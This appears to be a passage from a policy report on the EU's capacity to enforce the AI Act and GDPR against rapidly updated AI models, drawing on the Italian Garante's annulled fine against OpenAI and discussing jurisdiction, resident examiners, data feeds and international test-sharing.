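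An agent's risk depends largely on what customers let it do after release. A firm might first let an agent read its email and later let it make payments, at which point a mistake by the same model can cost the firm money. Providers must update their risk assessments after release, but Gardhouse and colleagues think periodic reports will generally meet that duty. Officials may then have reports that were accurate when written but miss the most serious effects. If officials don't know what current agents can do, they will also struggle to judge whether a provider's tests are "state of the art", as the code requires.

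A defender of the Act could reply that officials do not have to wait for reports, because they can demand documents and access to a model. They also get new information after release from incident reports, complaints and whistleblowers, and companies that sign the code must keep their model reports up to date. In principle, the AI Office can therefore have very current information.

This answers the legal question well, but most of these powers help only after somebody has noticed a problem. The code also allows a long gap of six months between routine reports. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks in its first year, so two major updates could fall between reports if the company considered neither material. By early December, the AI Office had still only requested information in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The Office's limited ability to use its powers is therefore a bigger weakness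 than any gap in the powers themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues partly agree, concluding that new rules alone will not solve the problem.

Officials also depend on what providers tell them. A provider usually decides for itself whether its system is high-risk, and even an honest one may get this wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40 per cent did not fit clearly into one of the Act's risk categories. The code lets companies choose the safety measures they consider "appropriate", so two companies can both report that they comply while taking quite different measures.

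The Hugging Face breach showed how much regulators depend on companies for information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). A regulator with 38 safety staff cannot check every statement companies make, but it could pick a few from each report at random and ask for the underlying test records, so that companies would not know in advance which claims they had to prove.

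### Three years in Italy

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, brought the only European case over the launch of generative AI that has ended in a fine. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations in 2023, but none had published a final decision on the launch period by March 2026.

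The Garante acted on its own initiative after press reports of a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). It blocked the processing of Italian users' data ten days later. The dates of the case below come from the Court of Rome's judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The last column shows OpenAI's releases and retirements in ChatGPT.

| Date | Step in the case | Time since the block | Models in ChatGPT |
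|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante imposes the block | | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which was two weeks old |
| 11 April 2023 | It suspends the block on conditions | 12 days | The same |
| 26 January 2024 | It brings formal charges | 10 months | Later versions of both |
| 2 November 2024 | It fines OpenAI €15 million | 19 months | GPT-4o is the main model, and GPT-3.5 has been gone since July |
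| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the fine | Almost 36 months | GPT-4 has been gone since April 2025, and GPT-5 arrived that August |

GPT-3.5 lasted about 20 months in ChatGPT and GPT-4 about 25. OpenAI had removed GPT-3.5 by the time of the fine, and both models by the time the court ruled. It released GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 at intervals of 14 to 15 months, with other models in between, so even the 19 months up to the fine were longer than a generation. Major updates are more frequent than new generations. At the rate of GPT-4o's first year, a company would make about eight in 19 months and 15 in three years.

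The urgent block worked much faster. Cross-Border Data Forum credits it with bringing about privacy information, a way to opt out of training and an age check, all within weeks. But the Garante had also ordered OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May 2023, and when it fined the company a year and a half later, it was still accusing OpenAI of not having done so. A quick order therefore needs a set date for checking that every part of it has been carried out.

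Ireland's data-protection authority also got results without a fine. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and more technical safeguards. In August 2024 the authority went to the High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, and by September X had agreed to stop permanently. Both interventions concerned training, so the authority didn't have to act before a finished product went out of use.

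One Italian case is not enough to predict how long AI Act cases will take. It concerned a new kind of product under a law written before generative AI, and the appeal took 16 of the 36 months. The AI Act allows officials to give companies as little as a few weeks to respond, so officials who had their evidence ready could issue an order between two updates. The investigation is likely to take most of the time, as it has in the Commission's case over Grok, which was still open after ten months.

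### Decisions about a model that has gone

A regulator can still punish a company over a model it has already withdrawn, and the decision can clarify the law for others. But a late decision does not help people using the current product, and an order to restrict or recall the old model may have no practical effect. The order does not automatically cover the replacement, because under the Commission's guidelines a successor with its own main pre-training run is a different model.

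Officials should therefore test the successor on the questions the old model failed before they issue an order. If it fails too, the order can name both models. If it passes, there may be nothing left to correct, but officials still have to decide whether the company deserves a penalty. They also need to check whether the old model has been withdrawn, since business customers may still be using it.

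If a company has deleted the version of a model that gave dangerous answers, officials have only saved conversations as evidence, and the company can argue that these were unusual. Officials should order the company to preserve that version when they send their first information request. Storing a copy costs little compared with training a model.

As in the Grok affair, findings about a company's practices stay useful longer than findings about a particular model. The Garante accused OpenAI of training without first identifying a legal basis and of having no system to check users' ages. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o would not by itself have fixed either problem.

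### Companies abroad and several regulators at home

The Court of Rome annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under EU data-protection rules, a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it is established. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante brought charges. The Garante sent Ireland the breaches it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished. The court held that the Garante should have handed over the whole case, because a change of establishment counts if it happens before an authority's final decision.

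*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the ruling, warns that this may leave nobody able to punish the earlier breaches. It questions whether Ireland can act on conduct that ended before OpenAI had any base there. Its example is DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek gained a recognised base a month before the first fine, all those cases could collapse.

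The court had some support for its reading. A 2019 opinion by the EU's data-protection board says pending cases move to the new lead authority when a company from outside the EU sets up a base there, and other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. But the opinion is only guidance, and the judgment does not explain how Ireland could punish the earlier conduct. The EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the question for every member state.

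A provider can't escape the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by choosing where to put its office, because the Commission alone enforces them. The Act also covers companies outside the EU that sell there. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Commission can fine a company that refuses to cooperate but needs national authorities to use physical force. Those authorities can enter business premises only in their own countries, so they can't enter a laboratory in California.

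Pressure from foreign governments can also make an authority hesitate, even when it has enough staff and a strong case. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that the Commission's leaders had yet to decide whether to tighten regulation, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

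Smaller foreign companies are harder for regulators to track. In July 2026 the Garante fined the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, €158,000. Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026) lists the company's delay in naming an EU representative among its faults. Without a representative, an authority may not know where to send its questions.

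Several regulators can be responsible for the same product. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so its Digital Services Act team examines risks from the product's design and use. The AI Office examines the model and the system under the AI Act, and Ireland's authority leads on data protection. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that the two Commission teams link their risk assessments and agree on a shared way of ranking risks. The teams could start with a simpler step, a shared list of open cases with one official responsible for each, so that a company doesn't have to answer the same question twice and the teams don't both miss a fault.

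Agents often use other firms' tools that count as neither models nor AI systems, so the makers of these tools fall outside all the Act's main categories. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information authorities already collect under the Act. That would help officials see a fault that appears in several products, but it would not give them power over the toolmakers.

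### What more capacity would cost

Resident examiners, who work inside a company, would address the shortages of both people and access. Base pay for the 75 to 100 needed at five companies would be roughly $4 million to $11 million a year on the AI Office's scale, $9 million to $18 million on the British institute's, and $18 million to $42 million at the leading companies' European rates. Travel, security and computing would cost extra. Even the highest figure is small compared with the largest fines the AI Act allows. Finding 100 suitable people would be harder than paying them, and examiners might still come to side with the companies they supervise.

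The US SAFE AI Act, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared with competing proposals, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, giving American officials access to offices that their European counterparts cannot enter. But the bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. That is longer than the time between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the evaluators would probably be examining different models from those Congress had debated.

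Standing access would let officials test each new version as soon as it appeared, without first adopting a formal decision, as the Commission must now. A permanent test account is cheap and carries little risk. Permanent access to a model's weights is much more dangerous, because a thief could use any additional route to them. A sensible compromise would give officials a permanent account for routine tests, and access to the weights only for a particular investigation and on the company's premises.

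Automatic data feeds would suit an authority with few staff. A provider could send a record whenever it changed a model, filter or standing instruction, along with weekly counts of incidents and of alarms that reviewers had confirmed. Most large providers presumably hold much of this data already, so the main work would be agreeing on a common format and protecting the data. The law may also need to change, because an information request under the AI Act must state a purpose and a deadline, which fits a single answer better than a permanent feed.

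A feed contains only what the provider puts into it, so officials would need an independent check. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues' cheap method for detecting changes could reveal some that were missing from the feed. Officials would still have to investigate each alarm, and a regulator that collected data from 50 companies would learn nothing from it unless it hired people to read it.

Countries could also share the work of testing, because companies sell much the same models everywhere. Uuk reports that the EU has backed an initiative led by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The United States, home to most of the leading companies, opposes international regulation. A smaller group of countries could still divide the expensive tests, such as those that check whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, and exchange the results.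 They would first need rules for sharing confidential findings, and they would have to trust tests they had not run. Each country would still have to test products in its own languages, because a shared test in English would have missed the dangerous advice that the invented chatbot gave in Polish.
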